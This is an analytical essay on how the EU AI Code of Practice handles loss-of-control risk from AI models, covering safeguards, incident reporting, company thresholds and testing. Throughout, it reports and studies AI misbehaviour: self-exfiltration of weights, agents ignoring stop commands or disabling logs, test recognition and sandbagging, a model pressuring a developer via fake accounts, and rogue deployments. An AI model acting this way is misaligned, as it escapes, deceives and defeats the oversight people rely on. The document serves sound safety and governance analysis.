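Soon after the Code came out, the law firm Paul, Weiss noted in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* that the drafters had cut back the detail on what Frameworks should contain and relied more on general principles. The firm suggested that the Commission might be hoping for companies to converge on common requirements. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, found that providers still had "considerable discretion" on biological risk,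 and that differences in methods, baselines and reporting made their results hard to compare. The problem is probably worse for loss of control, which has fewer accepted tests.

This freedom has some limits. Evaluations, risk models and estimates must be at least state of the art, which the glossary defines as going beyond "best practice". Best practice means the methods that providers themselves accept as best, so a company that falls behind its competitors will struggle to meet the standard. The standard constrains companies much less if the whole industry is lax, although it also refers to the forefront of research, which includes work outside the companies.

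A company may also change its tiers, even after seeing a worrying test result, but it must record how and why it changed the Framework and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. The AI Office can then compare the old threshold with the model's score. It sent companies its first formal requests for information under its enforcement powers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

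*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that such access is not enough. Safety depends partly on judgements, such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and companies do not have to disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. The criticism is slightly overstated for signatories, because Measure 10.1 requires them to keep a record of key decisions in their risk assessments, which the AI Office can request. But the record is not public, and the AI Office has to know what to ask for. A shared list of choices would help with both problems. It would also make it easier to see, for example, if one company stopped testing after 300 attempts and another after 3,000.

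Some Frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which cover what a company may do if a competitor releases a potentially unsafe model. On 17 July 2026, the AI Office told signatories to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

Even that seems generous, because Measure 4.2 has no exception for competition. The argument for such an exception is that a company adds little danger by releasing something already available elsewhere. This makes some sense for CBRN, where an attacker who can already get help from one model gains little from a second. It makes much less sense for loss of control, because a competitor's failure to control its model doesn't make another company's model easier to shut down.

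## What safeguards and incident reports does the Code require?

A company that finds the risk of loss of control unacceptable must add safeguards and reassess the model before proceeding. Commitment 5 of the Code covers safety measures, which shape the model's behaviour or limit who can use it. Commitment 6 covers security measures, which stop anyone, including the model itself, from taking the model's weights. If certain harms still occur, Commitment 9 requires the company to send the AI Office a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. But people can lose control of a model without any of these harms occurring, and the Code deals with those cases less directly.

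### Safety measures

Measure 5.1 requires a company's safety measures to be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. The measure lists eight examples, none of them compulsory. A company could adopt all eight and still fall short if the risk remained unacceptable, or it could comply with a method that isn't on the list. Under recital (a), appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

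Some of the examples, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, mainly address misuse. Others directly address what a model does of its own accord. For instance, cleaning the training data can keep a model from picking up unwanted tendencies. The Code mentions data that might lead to "unfaithful chain-of-thought traces". A chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, and it is unfaithful if it doesn't reflect how the model reached the answer.

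Another measure on the list, which the Code classes as "emerging", is making a model's reasoning transparent. Staff or a monitoring program can then read the reasoning for signs that the model plans to deceive someone or avoid being shut down, but they will learn little if the reasoning is unfaithful and doesn't show what the model is doing.

The Code's same class includes defences against a model's ability to subvert its other safeguards. For example, a coding agent that can edit its company's software might turn off the program that logs its actions. The Code does not specify a defence, but one obvious option is to run the logging program on a machine the agent cannot reach.

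Staged access means opening a model to vetted users first and to more people as monitoring results come in. A company can also hold back the weights at first, which is particularly useful against loss of control because the company can still withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers. For agents, the list includes tools for monitoring incidents and ways of identifying models. If an agent ran on someone else's server without permission, the server's owner could use an identifier to find out whom to contact.

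Safety measures must also be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The Code gives two examples of such pressure: jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into ignoring its rules, and fine-tuning attacks, in which they retrain it to do so. Both come from people, but with loss of control, the pressure may come from the model itself. Appendix 3.3 partly addresses this gap by requiring companies to test how far anyone or anything has "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" their safeguards, and how likely the safeguards are to become more or less effective.

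Companies must then describe the limitations of their safeguards in the Model Report. The Code gives the example of training a model on samples of bad behaviour, which can make later bad behaviour harder to spot. This is a danger with deception, since a model that learns to avoid obvious lies may tell less obvious ones instead.

The open standard leaves room for better methods, which the field needs. But because there is no checklist, the AI Office has to argue that a company's whole set of safeguards was inadequate for the risk, rather than point to a missing item.

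### The model as an insider threat

Measure 6.1 requires a company to set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its defences should withstand. The goal must cover outside groups roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It must also cover insiders, including AI models. These models often work inside the company's network, with access to code and data that outsiders would have to break in to reach.

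Appendix 4.4 sets four objectives for insider threats and lists a method for each. Two of the methods, background checks and staff training, deal with people. The third is to run models in sandboxes, which are environments isolated from the rest of the network, to reduce the risk of self-exfiltration. The fourth is to check training data for signs of tampering, to reduce the risk that a model sabotages the training or use of models.

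The Code's method against sabotage, checking the data, is narrower than its objective. It could catch the poisoning in the third draft's sample risk tier, but not the back doors. Appendix 4.3 adds a review of the software interfaces that give access to unreleased weights, but a model could plant a back door elsewhere. A company that takes the objective seriously would also need to check code that its models write.

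Several general security measures guard against theft of the weights by the model itself as well as by people. The company must keep a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, with alerts when a copy goes to a device outside its control. It must also harden the interfaces through which people and programs reach the weights, for instance by limiting how fast data can leave. A large model's weights take up a lot of storage, so this limit gives staff more time to notice a theft.

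The company must check that its defences work, and here the Code seems to have been designed with employees in mind. 

The Code's listed method for testing insider defences is "periodic personnel integrity testing". The equivalent for a model would be to give it an apparent chance to escape and see whether it tries. The Code separately requires frequent red-teaming, or simulated attacks, which could include such a test.

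A company may replace any listed method with another that achieves the same objective, provided it justifies the change in its Model Report. It may also phase in its defences as a model becomes more capable. The company must protect a model until it publishes the weights or securely deletes them, and this includes retired models whose weights it has kept.

### The exemption for weaker models

A model is exempt from all of Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, presumably because a thief gains little from stealing a model when a better one is free. As open models improve, the exemption will cover more of the models that companies keep private.

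The argument is weaker for self-exfiltration. A model could be less capable than an open one but more likely to try to copy itself, and the open model's existence would not help anyone switch off the copy. A weaker model is also less likely to succeed in escaping, which supports the exemption. But the Code does not specify how to compare models with different strengths, such as when one is better at chemistry and the other at hacking.

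The safety measures in Commitment 5 still apply to exempt models. If a company's assessment shows an unacceptable risk that such a model will copy itself, the company must reduce that risk, and a sandbox may be the best way to do so. The AI Act also requires adequate cybersecurity, with no such exemption. A company that uses the exemption is therefore relying on the AI Office to accept a low level of protection as adequate.

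### Responsibility inside the company

Commitment 8 requires a company to give the people who oversee, own, monitor and check its systemic risks enough staff, money, information and computing power. The company must also promote a "healthy risk culture", in which, for example, staff feel able to raise concerns and face no retaliation for informing the authorities. The European Commission study of October 2026 focuses on how to divide these roles, which it identifies as the area most in need of clarification, and provides a detailed checklist. The division matters after an incident because the executives who own the risk also manage the response. These executives may be the heads of research or product, who could end up investigating a failure of their own model.

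### Deadlines for incident reports

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but gives no number of days. Measure 9.3 of the Code does:

| First report due within | What the model's involvement led to | In the AI Act's definition of a serious incident? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes |
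| 5 days | A serious cybersecurity breach, including self-exfiltration | No |
| 10 days | A person's death | Yes |
| 15 days | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | Yes |

The reporting deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, which may be well after the event. The company needs only a reasonable suspicion, not proof, that the model caused the harm or contributed to it indirectly. The deadlines appear to be in calendar days, since the Code specifies "business days" elsewhere. The Code also allows delays in "exceptional circumstances" but gives no examples.

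The first report covers the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its role. It also describes the company's response and any action the company recommends to the authorities. The company notes anything it doesn't yet know. The analysis of root causes, including which safeguards failed, can come in a later report. This is reasonable for loss of control, because working out why a model acted as it did may take weeks.

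The company must send an update at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days. It must keep its records for at least five years.

The European Commission published a reporting template with fields that match Commitment 9 on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out that the template lacks a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

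Measure 9.1 also requires providers to look for incidents by reviewing sources such as police and media reports, social media and research papers. They must also tell customers and users how to report a problem. Providers often depend on such reports when an agent misbehaves inside another firm's product, because they may see little of what happened there.

The company investigates the causes of an incident itself. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* criticises the EU rules for not requiring an independent external investigation. This is a serious weakness when investigating loss-of-control incidents, because the same company that misjudged its model's behaviour is responsible for explaining it.

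### A worked example

The invented company Tarnwick began selling its model Tarn-3 in September 2027. On 20 February 2028, during an unattended job, Tarn-3 copies its weights to an outside server. Tarnwick had feared such an escape, but nobody notices it for ten days.

| Date in 2028 | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Tarnwick learns that Tarn-3 copied out its weights |
| 6 March | First report due, five days later |
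| 3 April | Update due, four weeks after the first report |
| 10 April | Tarnwick resolves the incident |
| 9 June | Final report due, 60 days after resolution |

The four weeks run from the day Tarnwick sends its first report, so if it had reported on 4 March, the update would have been due on 1 April. Because Tarnwick resolves the incident on 10 April, it does not have to send a second update on 1 May. The April update must include whatever Tarnwick has found by then, but the AI Office might not get a full analysis of the causes until 9 June, 100 days after Tarnwick learned of the escape.

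Tarnwick must also revisit its Model Report, in which it justified the release partly by arguing that escapes would be extremely rare. It cannot wait for the final incident report before deciding whether the risk is still acceptable.

Tarnwick can treat the incident as resolved only after it has taken measures to repair the harm, "if possible", and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. Here, it gets the hosting company to delete the copy and closes the route that Tarn-3 used. If Tarnwick could not find the copy, it would be hard to argue that it had dealt with the risk, because the model might still be running somewhere. On that reading, Tarnwick would have to keep sending updates every four weeks until it found the copy or could show that the copy no longer posed a systemic risk.

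### Loss of control without a listed harm

The five-day deadline is the most relevant to loss of control but has the weakest legal basis. Under the Code's glossary, the AI Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the definition in Article 3(49), which covers an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads to one of the listed harms. The list does not include cybersecurity breaches or self-exfiltration.

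On a narrow reading, Measure 9.3 only sets the timing of reports, and a company must report an escape only if the escape also causes a harm on the Act's list. Tarnwick might then argue that it did not have to report the escape. The weights are valuable, but copying them left the original intact, so whether this was serious harm to property is debatable.

On a broader reading, signatories agreed to report self-exfiltration when they accepted a measure that mentions it by name. Otherwise, the five-day deadline would do little more than speed up reports that were already due within 10 or 15 days. The narrow reading fits the glossary better, but recital (i) calls for a purpose-based interpretation, which supports the broader one. A signatory would be wise to report. Under recital (j), a report is "not an admission of wrongdoing", which makes reporting easier.

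Other losses of control fall outside the reporting duty on either reading. Suppose an agent ignores repeated commands to stop and spends six hours reorganising a customer's files without damaging any. People have lost the ability to shut it down reliably, but nobody has suffered a listed harm. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another possible example from testing, in which an Anthropic model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real US government website.

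The fundamental-rights category may cover some events that look harmless. It requires a breach of the relevant EU law but, unlike the health and property categories, does not require the harm to be serious. If the agent had exposed customers' personal data while moving the files, that could be a breach of data protection law and therefore reportable.

In September 2025, the European Commission (2025) issued draft guidance on serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, a separate category under the Act. The draft expressly does not cover the reporting duty of general-purpose model providers, but that duty uses the same definition of a serious incident, in Article 3(49), so the draft is still a useful guide to terms such as "serious harm". It does not settle whether an escape that causes no further damage counts as a serious incident.

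Two incidents in 2026 exposed this uncertainty. OpenAI reported that its agents had taken over a German wiki, but *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) found it hard to fit the event within the Act's definition of a serious incident. OpenAI had not filed a formal report on the other incident, known as RubyGems, when Euractiv published *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that September.

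### Near misses

The Code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. The agent that ignored its stop commands would qualify if it could easily have deleted a hospital's records instead of rearranging a customer's files. Many losses of control without a listed harm are probably near misses. Hennis points out that the AI Act does not mention the term.

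Companies do not have to report a near miss to the AI Office as a separate event, but they must take it into account in other ways:

- When a company identifies the systemic risks of a model, it must consider information about near misses involving that model and similar ones.
- If a near miss suggests that a model's risks are no longer acceptable, the company must reassess its Safety and Security Framework.
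- If a near miss seriously undermines the case for a model's safety, the company must update the Model Report.
- If a serious incident does occur, the company must report any patterns that may be connected to it, which can include data on earlier near misses.

The AI Office may hear about a near miss late or not at all, because the company decides whether it was important enough to require an update to the Model Report and has five business days after approving the new version to share it. A company whose agent kept running for six hours after being told to stop might consider this a harmless glitch and tell nobody, even if other companies' agents had begun to do the same.

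## How have companies set loss-of-control thresholds, and can these be measured?

Companies measure different things when they assess loss of control. OpenAI and Anthropic have set thresholds mainly for AI that speeds up AI research. Google DeepMind also has a threshold for models that could get round human oversight, while xAI checks how often a model lies. The Code allows this because each signatory chooses its own risk tiers.

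### Four companies' thresholds

The table below draws on the companies' public policies: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), xAI's Risk Management Framework (August 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025). For Anthropic, it uses the approach in the company's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which includes an updated threshold for automated AI research.

The last two rows come from the August 2025 version of the template that METR wrote for companies to adapt. When METR revised the text in November 2025, it warned that it did not consider the example state of the art or believe the example would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

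| Source | Part of the risk | Threshold | Evidence | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI self-improvement | High: as useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer. Critical: fully automated AI research, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Coding and machine-learning benchmarks, such as MLE-bench and PaperBench | High: stronger security. Critical: development stops until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
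| Anthropic | Automated AI research | Early warning: AI doubles the pace of research | Productivity indicators and staff judgement | Anthropic argues in a Risk Report that the risk is low |
| Anthropic | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | No number; a verbal rating such as "low" | Tests of behaviour and covert abilities, and checks on monitoring | The same |
| Google DeepMind | AI research | AI progress becomes substantially faster than its historical rate, or a model can replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at similar cost | Machine-learning tasks | Stronger security, and a safety case even before large-scale internal use |
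| Google DeepMind | "Instrumental reasoning" | The model is stealthy and aware enough of its situation that Google cannot rule out its undermining human control | Tests of stealth and situational awareness | Automated monitoring of the model's reasoning |
| xAI | Loss of control | The model lies in half or more of the cases on the MASK benchmark | MASK | xAI does not deploy the model |
| METR's example | AI research | The model completes projects that take experts at least eight hours, with 50% reliability, or more than doubles researchers' speed | Machine-learning projects | Stronger security, limits on the model's access, and a safety case that a third party approves |
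| METR's example | Sabotage | The model could undermine critical safety work, help itself escape or corrupt its successors | No specific score | Monitoring of its reasoning, minimal permissions, and public disclosure |

OpenAI's framework leaves out much of what the Code means by loss of control. The company put self-replication, sandbagging and the undermining of safeguards among its "research categories", which it studies but has not set thresholds for. A model could become much better at hiding its abilities without reaching any of OpenAI's thresholds, provided it did not also become much better at AI research.

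xAI has the opposite gap. It is the only one of the four to use the name "loss of control" for its category, but its threshold concerns honesty alone. The MASK benchmark first asks a model neutral questions to find out what it believes, then puts it under pressure to say something else. An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's own belief, so a model that is simply mistaken does not fail. This is a clever way to separate deception from error. But a model that lies 49% of the time would pass, and the benchmark would not show whether the model can copy itself or build other models.

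Taken alone, xAI's MASK threshold also does not appear to satisfy the Code, which requires companies to define their tiers at least by capabilities. MASK measures lying under pressure, which is a propensity rather than a capability.

That doesn't prove that xAI is in breach, because a company may have told the regulator more than its public policy contains. Signatories send the AI Office an unredacted Framework, and some have written separate documents about compliance. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI set out how its safety practices match the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

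Anthropic has two safety frameworks. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that it was the first company to supplement its main safety policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework", which in his view contained no binding provisions on internal use of models. He also criticised the company for dropping its commitment to slow down or stop, regardless of competitors, if it could not give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. This defence has some merit, because a company that commits to a badly chosen threshold may have to act on a meaningless result. But having two frameworks also means that a regulator may not be able to hold the company to the better-known one.

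Google DeepMind's categories are the broadest, since they address both AI research and the undermining of oversight. Its oversight threshold is also unusual because a model meets it once Google can no longer rule out that the model would undermine human control, even if Google has not found that it would. This standard suits a risk with no agreed test, but whether a model meets it depends on how much doubt Google is prepared to accept.

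### Has AI doubled the pace of research?

Of these thresholds, those for automated AI research look the easiest to measure. But Anthropic's recent experience suggests that companies may not be able to tell clearly whether a model has crossed even these when they most need to know.

In 2025, the threshold in Anthropic's policy was whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. Anthropic assessed this with tests of programming and research skills. By February 2026, its models scored so high on most of these tests that further progress would barely register, a problem researchers call saturation. Anthropic then had to rely mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim that the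 risk was very low.

A staff survey has some value because people who use a model every day may notice weaknesses that a benchmark misses. But 16 colleagues are a small sample, they may share blind spots, and their employer has an interest in the answer.

The updated threshold appears to depend on whether AI has doubled the pace of Anthropic's research. In August, the company said publicly that AI was making this work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR used one of the company's leading indicators to calculate a speed-up of 1.97.

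No available method can reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2. An error of 2% could move the estimate across the threshold, and estimates of research productivity are much rougher than that. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This seems right, because the public wording implied a margin that hardly existed.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. The two conclusions are compatible, since an early warning should come before the danger. But Anthropic and METR had seen much of the same evidence and did not agree on whether the models had crossed the threshold.

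Part of the problem is deciding what has doubled. Suppose that researchers spend half their time writing code, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. Coding then takes 5% of the original working time and everything else still takes 50%, so the whole job takes 55% as long as before and is about 1.8 times faster (1/0.55). In general, if AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the overall speed-up is 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). Even instantaneous coding would only double the overall speed, because the other half of the work would take as long as before.

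A company could therefore describe the same change as a tenfold acceleration or as less than a doubling. The formula also assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions. In practice, they might run many more experiments because the code takes less effort to write, which makes it unclear what to compare. METR's example refers to the speed of researchers' work, while Google DeepMind's threshold refers to AI progress as a whole. If computing power limits how many experiments a company can run, its researchers could work much faster without progress accelerating to a similar degree.

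Outsiders have little chance of settling such questions themselves. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for a related study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster, which is a legitimate safety concern as well as a commercial one. Even with access, METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to combine it.

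The doubling threshold also fits awkwardly with the Code's capability-based tiers, because the pace of a company's research depends not only on the model but also on how many copies the company runs, how much computing power it has and how well its staff use the tools. The company can tell whether the pace has doubled only after it has put the model to work. Testers can check METR's alternative, whether a model can complete an eight-hour project, beforehand. However, it is a less direct measure of the acceleration people worry about, and a test with a fixed task length will saturate just as the older tests did.

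### Why are tendencies harder to test than abilities?

Automated research is mainly a question of ability. Deception, power-seeking and resistance to new goals are also tendencies, which pose a different kind of problem.

One success in a test is enough to show that a model has an ability, such as copying itself to another computer. Measuring a tendency requires a different approach, because telling a model to escape doesn't show whether it would try without being told.

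A tendency also depends on the situation. A model might obey every stop command in thousands of short office tasks, then ignore one that would end a job it had been working on for a week. Testers have to guess which circumstances matter and reproduce them convincingly. They also have to interpret the model's behavior, because an agent that ignores a stop command may be resisting it or may have misread it, and a test score will not necessarily show which.

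This problem is much worse when models recognise tests. If testers see no bad behaviour in 1,000 trials, the 3/*n* rule from the Tarnwick example means that the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. But if the model recognises 90% of the trials as tests and always behaves well in them, only about 100 trials are evidence of its normal behaviour, and the true rate could be as high as 3 in 100, or 3%. If the model recognises every test, the results set no upper limit on the true rate. Testers seldom know which of these cases applies, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

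In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned in March that the model's awareness of tests might weaken the evidence from alignment testing. In its August report, Anthropic listed as a limitation the possibility that such awareness is "more prevalent than we believe".

A dispute that became public in October shows how hard it is to settle whether loss-of-control thresholds can be measured. During an evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic and the institute agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model in the tests and that newer models had behaved better. They disagreed about whether the improvement came from better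 training or from the newer models being better at detecting that they were being tested.

Both explanations predict the same good scores, so repeating the test would not show which is right. More realistic tests would help, because a model is less likely to recognize them as tests. But realism also carries risks. In the Mythos 5 case, the model targeted a real person who had nothing to do with the test.

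### Can a company estimate the probability?

The Code requires an estimate of probability and severity as well as a tier. For some risks, analysts can do this by breaking an attack into steps, estimating the chance that each succeeds, and combining the results. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* explains that this method works tolerably well for cyberattacks because security specialists have a standard catalogue of attack methods and decades of data on real attackers.

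Nobody has an established way to divide loss of control into steps, tests of models' tendencies are too immature to produce reliable numbers, and no catastrophic case has ever happened. The lack of past catastrophes is only somewhat reassuring, because a few years without one would be unsurprising whether the annual risk were one in a hundred or one in a million. A company would want to treat those two risks very differently.

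Companies can still formally meet the Code's requirement because it accepts verbal ratings. Anthropic relies on them heavily, rating different possibilities as "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely" and combining these judgements into an overall rating. Such terms can hide large differences in probability. Suppose a company thinks dangerous misalignment is "very unlikely" and its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to contain it. Those words could reasonably mean 2% and 60%, which would make the chance of uncontained misalignment 2% × 40%, or 0.8%. They could also reasonably mean 5% and 55%, which would make it 5% × 45%, or about 2.3%, nearly three times as high.

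A company could improve on this by giving a range for each term and stating which judgement affects the total most. The numbers would still be guesses, but the AI Office could see where two companies disagree.

### METR's review of the case on misalignment

Anthropic's August 2026 report is the most detailed public attempt to show that the risk from a company's own models is low. It is 186 pages long and covers February to July 2026, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

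The company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they would struggle to do serious harm unnoticed. It expects little harm from the misaligned behaviour it already knows about, and thinks it very unlikely that a model has severe, undetected misalignment running through all its behaviour. It also thinks its monitoring and security would probably prevent most kinds of catastrophe its models might attempt.

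The claim about undetected misalignment is the hardest to test. Anthropic supports it with four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misaligned models, a review of how it trained its current models, and tests of their behaviour. It thinks that each kind alone makes severe hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and argues that together they make it "very unlikely".

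Adding up evidence in this way is reasonable if the pieces are independent, but here they may not be. Anthropic's confidence in its earlier models presumably comes partly from the same sort of behavioural tests it used on the new ones. If models can pass those tests deceptively, that weakens two of the four pieces of evidence at the same time.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR reviewed this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, which the company has more power to improve.

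They were much more critical of the argument itself. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher level of risk. If the methods would have missed a higher risk, a reassuring result is weak evidence that the models are safe. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

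Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the models. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. The published criticism is harsh enough that Anthropic probably did not soften it much.

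METR had also agreed with Anthropic's conclusion a year earlier, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). That review covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, for which Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage as very low but not negligible. The two reviews offer limited reassurance about later models, because a conclusion that rests mostly on what models cannot do becomes weaker each time a company releases a more capable one, even if nothing else changes.

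In the first half of 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs autonomously without people knowing. The word "minimal" matters, because starting such a deployment is much easier than keeping it going or doing great damage with it. Still, the finding makes it harder for a company to argue that its models are safe because they could not act unnoticed.

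The Code requires a signatory to describe the conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. If the justification is that the model's capabilities are limited, the company should be able to name the new ability that would undermine it and test for that ability before each release. This is easier than proving that a model has no hidden goals.

### What does safety engineering offer instead?

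Some researchers think it is a mistake to focus so heavily on the model. They borrow a method called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long known that accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. STPA is based on a theory called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as keeping a system within set limits.

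Once an analyst using STPA has identified the losses to avoid and the hazardous states behind them, the next task is to map who controls what, through which commands, and with what feedback. The analyst then examines how each command could become unsafe. Barrett and colleagues list four ways, which are easiest to follow with the example of an operator who can stop an AI agent:

- The operator does not send the stop command when it is needed.
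- The operator sends it when it is not needed, perhaps halfway through an urgent repair.
- The command comes too late.
- It lasts for the wrong length of time, so that the agent pauses for an hour and then continues as before.

Finally, the analyst looks for the causes. A command might come late because the agent acts faster than the operator can read, an alert went to the wrong person, or a manager dislikes interrupting profitable work. Barrett and colleagues expect timing to be a particular problem because AI and its human controllers can work at very different speeds.

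In December 2025, Barrett and colleagues contributed a set of tables that connect these general failures with characteristics of AI. In one entry, a model's goals differ from those its designers intended, and it obeys a kill switch only when doing so does not interfere with its own goals. An engineer can use the tables to trace a failure back to its causes, and a regulator can use them to see which failures a characteristic of AI might produce. Barrett and colleagues tried out the approach on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

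They acknowledged that their analysis covers only a simple arrangement in which people directly control a process that contains AI, and only while that process is in operation. It excludes groups of interacting agents, models that improve themselves and systems with no single controller, which include some of the situations that most worry people about loss of control. The method helps people decide whether they could cope if a model's goals were bad, but it does not improve those goals.

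*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) studied a more realistic case, a coding agent that works inside an AI company and can change the company's software. The researchers based this generic company on public documents by firms such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They combined STPA with two related methods, STECA and FRAM. STECA looks for gaps in a plan before anyone has built the system. FRAM examines how small variations in everyday work can add up to a hazard without anything obviously breaking.

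STECA identified about 50 gaps or questions. The public documents were fairly detailed about technical defences, such as access controls and the monitoring of agents, but much vaguer about who was in charge. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* found no named person or body responsible for maintaining the access policy, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing or restricting a model, or reporting incidents. It found a named authority for extending an agent's use before a full audit, but none for reducing that use.

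Someone inside each company may well do these jobs. The researchers noted that they had found gaps in the public record, not necessarily in practice. But the AI Office can see documents that the public cannot, and it could ask each signatory who has the power to pause a model outside working hours.

The researchers also questioned whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough when an agent can take many actions in that time, and whether human reviewers can keep up with the amount of code that agents change. The FRAM analysis also identified a risk that reviewers who have approved hundreds of harmless changes may gradually check less carefully. The safeguard would then become weaker while still appearing on the list.

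Hazard analysis gives a company things it can count, such as the minutes between a harmful action and an alert, or the share of an agent's changes that a person has read. These measures do not fit neatly into capability tiers, but they would make a claim that "our safeguards are sufficient" much easier to check. Hazard analysis still does not solve the measurement problem as the Code frames it. It does not produce a probability, and it cannot show whether a model is deceiving its testers. Two teams could also draw the system differently and find different hazards, as the researchers acknowledged.

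It would be sensible for a signatory to use both approaches. Tests of ability show how much damage a model could do, and hazard analysis shows whether anyone could stop it. Neither requires knowing the model's goals, which nobody can yet measure well.

### What has the AI Office commissioned?

In 2025, the AI Office prepared a tender worth €9,080,000 for outside help with its own assessments of the risks of general-purpose models, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. Four of the six lots match the Code's named risks, with loss of control as the third. A fifth covers "sociotechnical" risks, and the last is for software to evaluate AI agents.

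The contractor for loss of control has to hold workshops with the AI Office and produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds. The AI Office also asked for new evaluation tools that will be private to the Commission. The contractor must also write a reference procedure for assessing the risk, create a template for reporting the results, and keep monitoring how the risk develops.

It is less clear who is doing this work or how far it has got. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, says in *AI safety project work* (2026) that it is working on the sociotechnical lot. The AI Office does not appear to have published any contractor's risk model or thresholds for loss of control.

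Keeping the evaluation tools private stops companies from training their models on the tests and makes models less likely to recognise them. But it also stops outside researchers from checking whether the tests are any good, and a company that disputes a result may not know exactly what the test involved.

The same reasoning does not apply to thresholds, because knowing where a threshold is does not by itself let a company cheat. A public threshold would also give signatories a common point of comparison, which they now lack. If the AI Office published even a rough, non-binding view of how much autonomy or stealth calls for stronger safeguards, a company with a much more lenient tier would have to explain the difference.

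## What can the AI Office enforce, and what has it done so far?

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose AI models and test the models itself. The Commission, which includes the AI Office, can also require safeguards, take a model off the EU market and fine its provider. By early December, the AI Office had requested information, the mildest of these powers. It does not appear to have announced any evaluation, order or fine.

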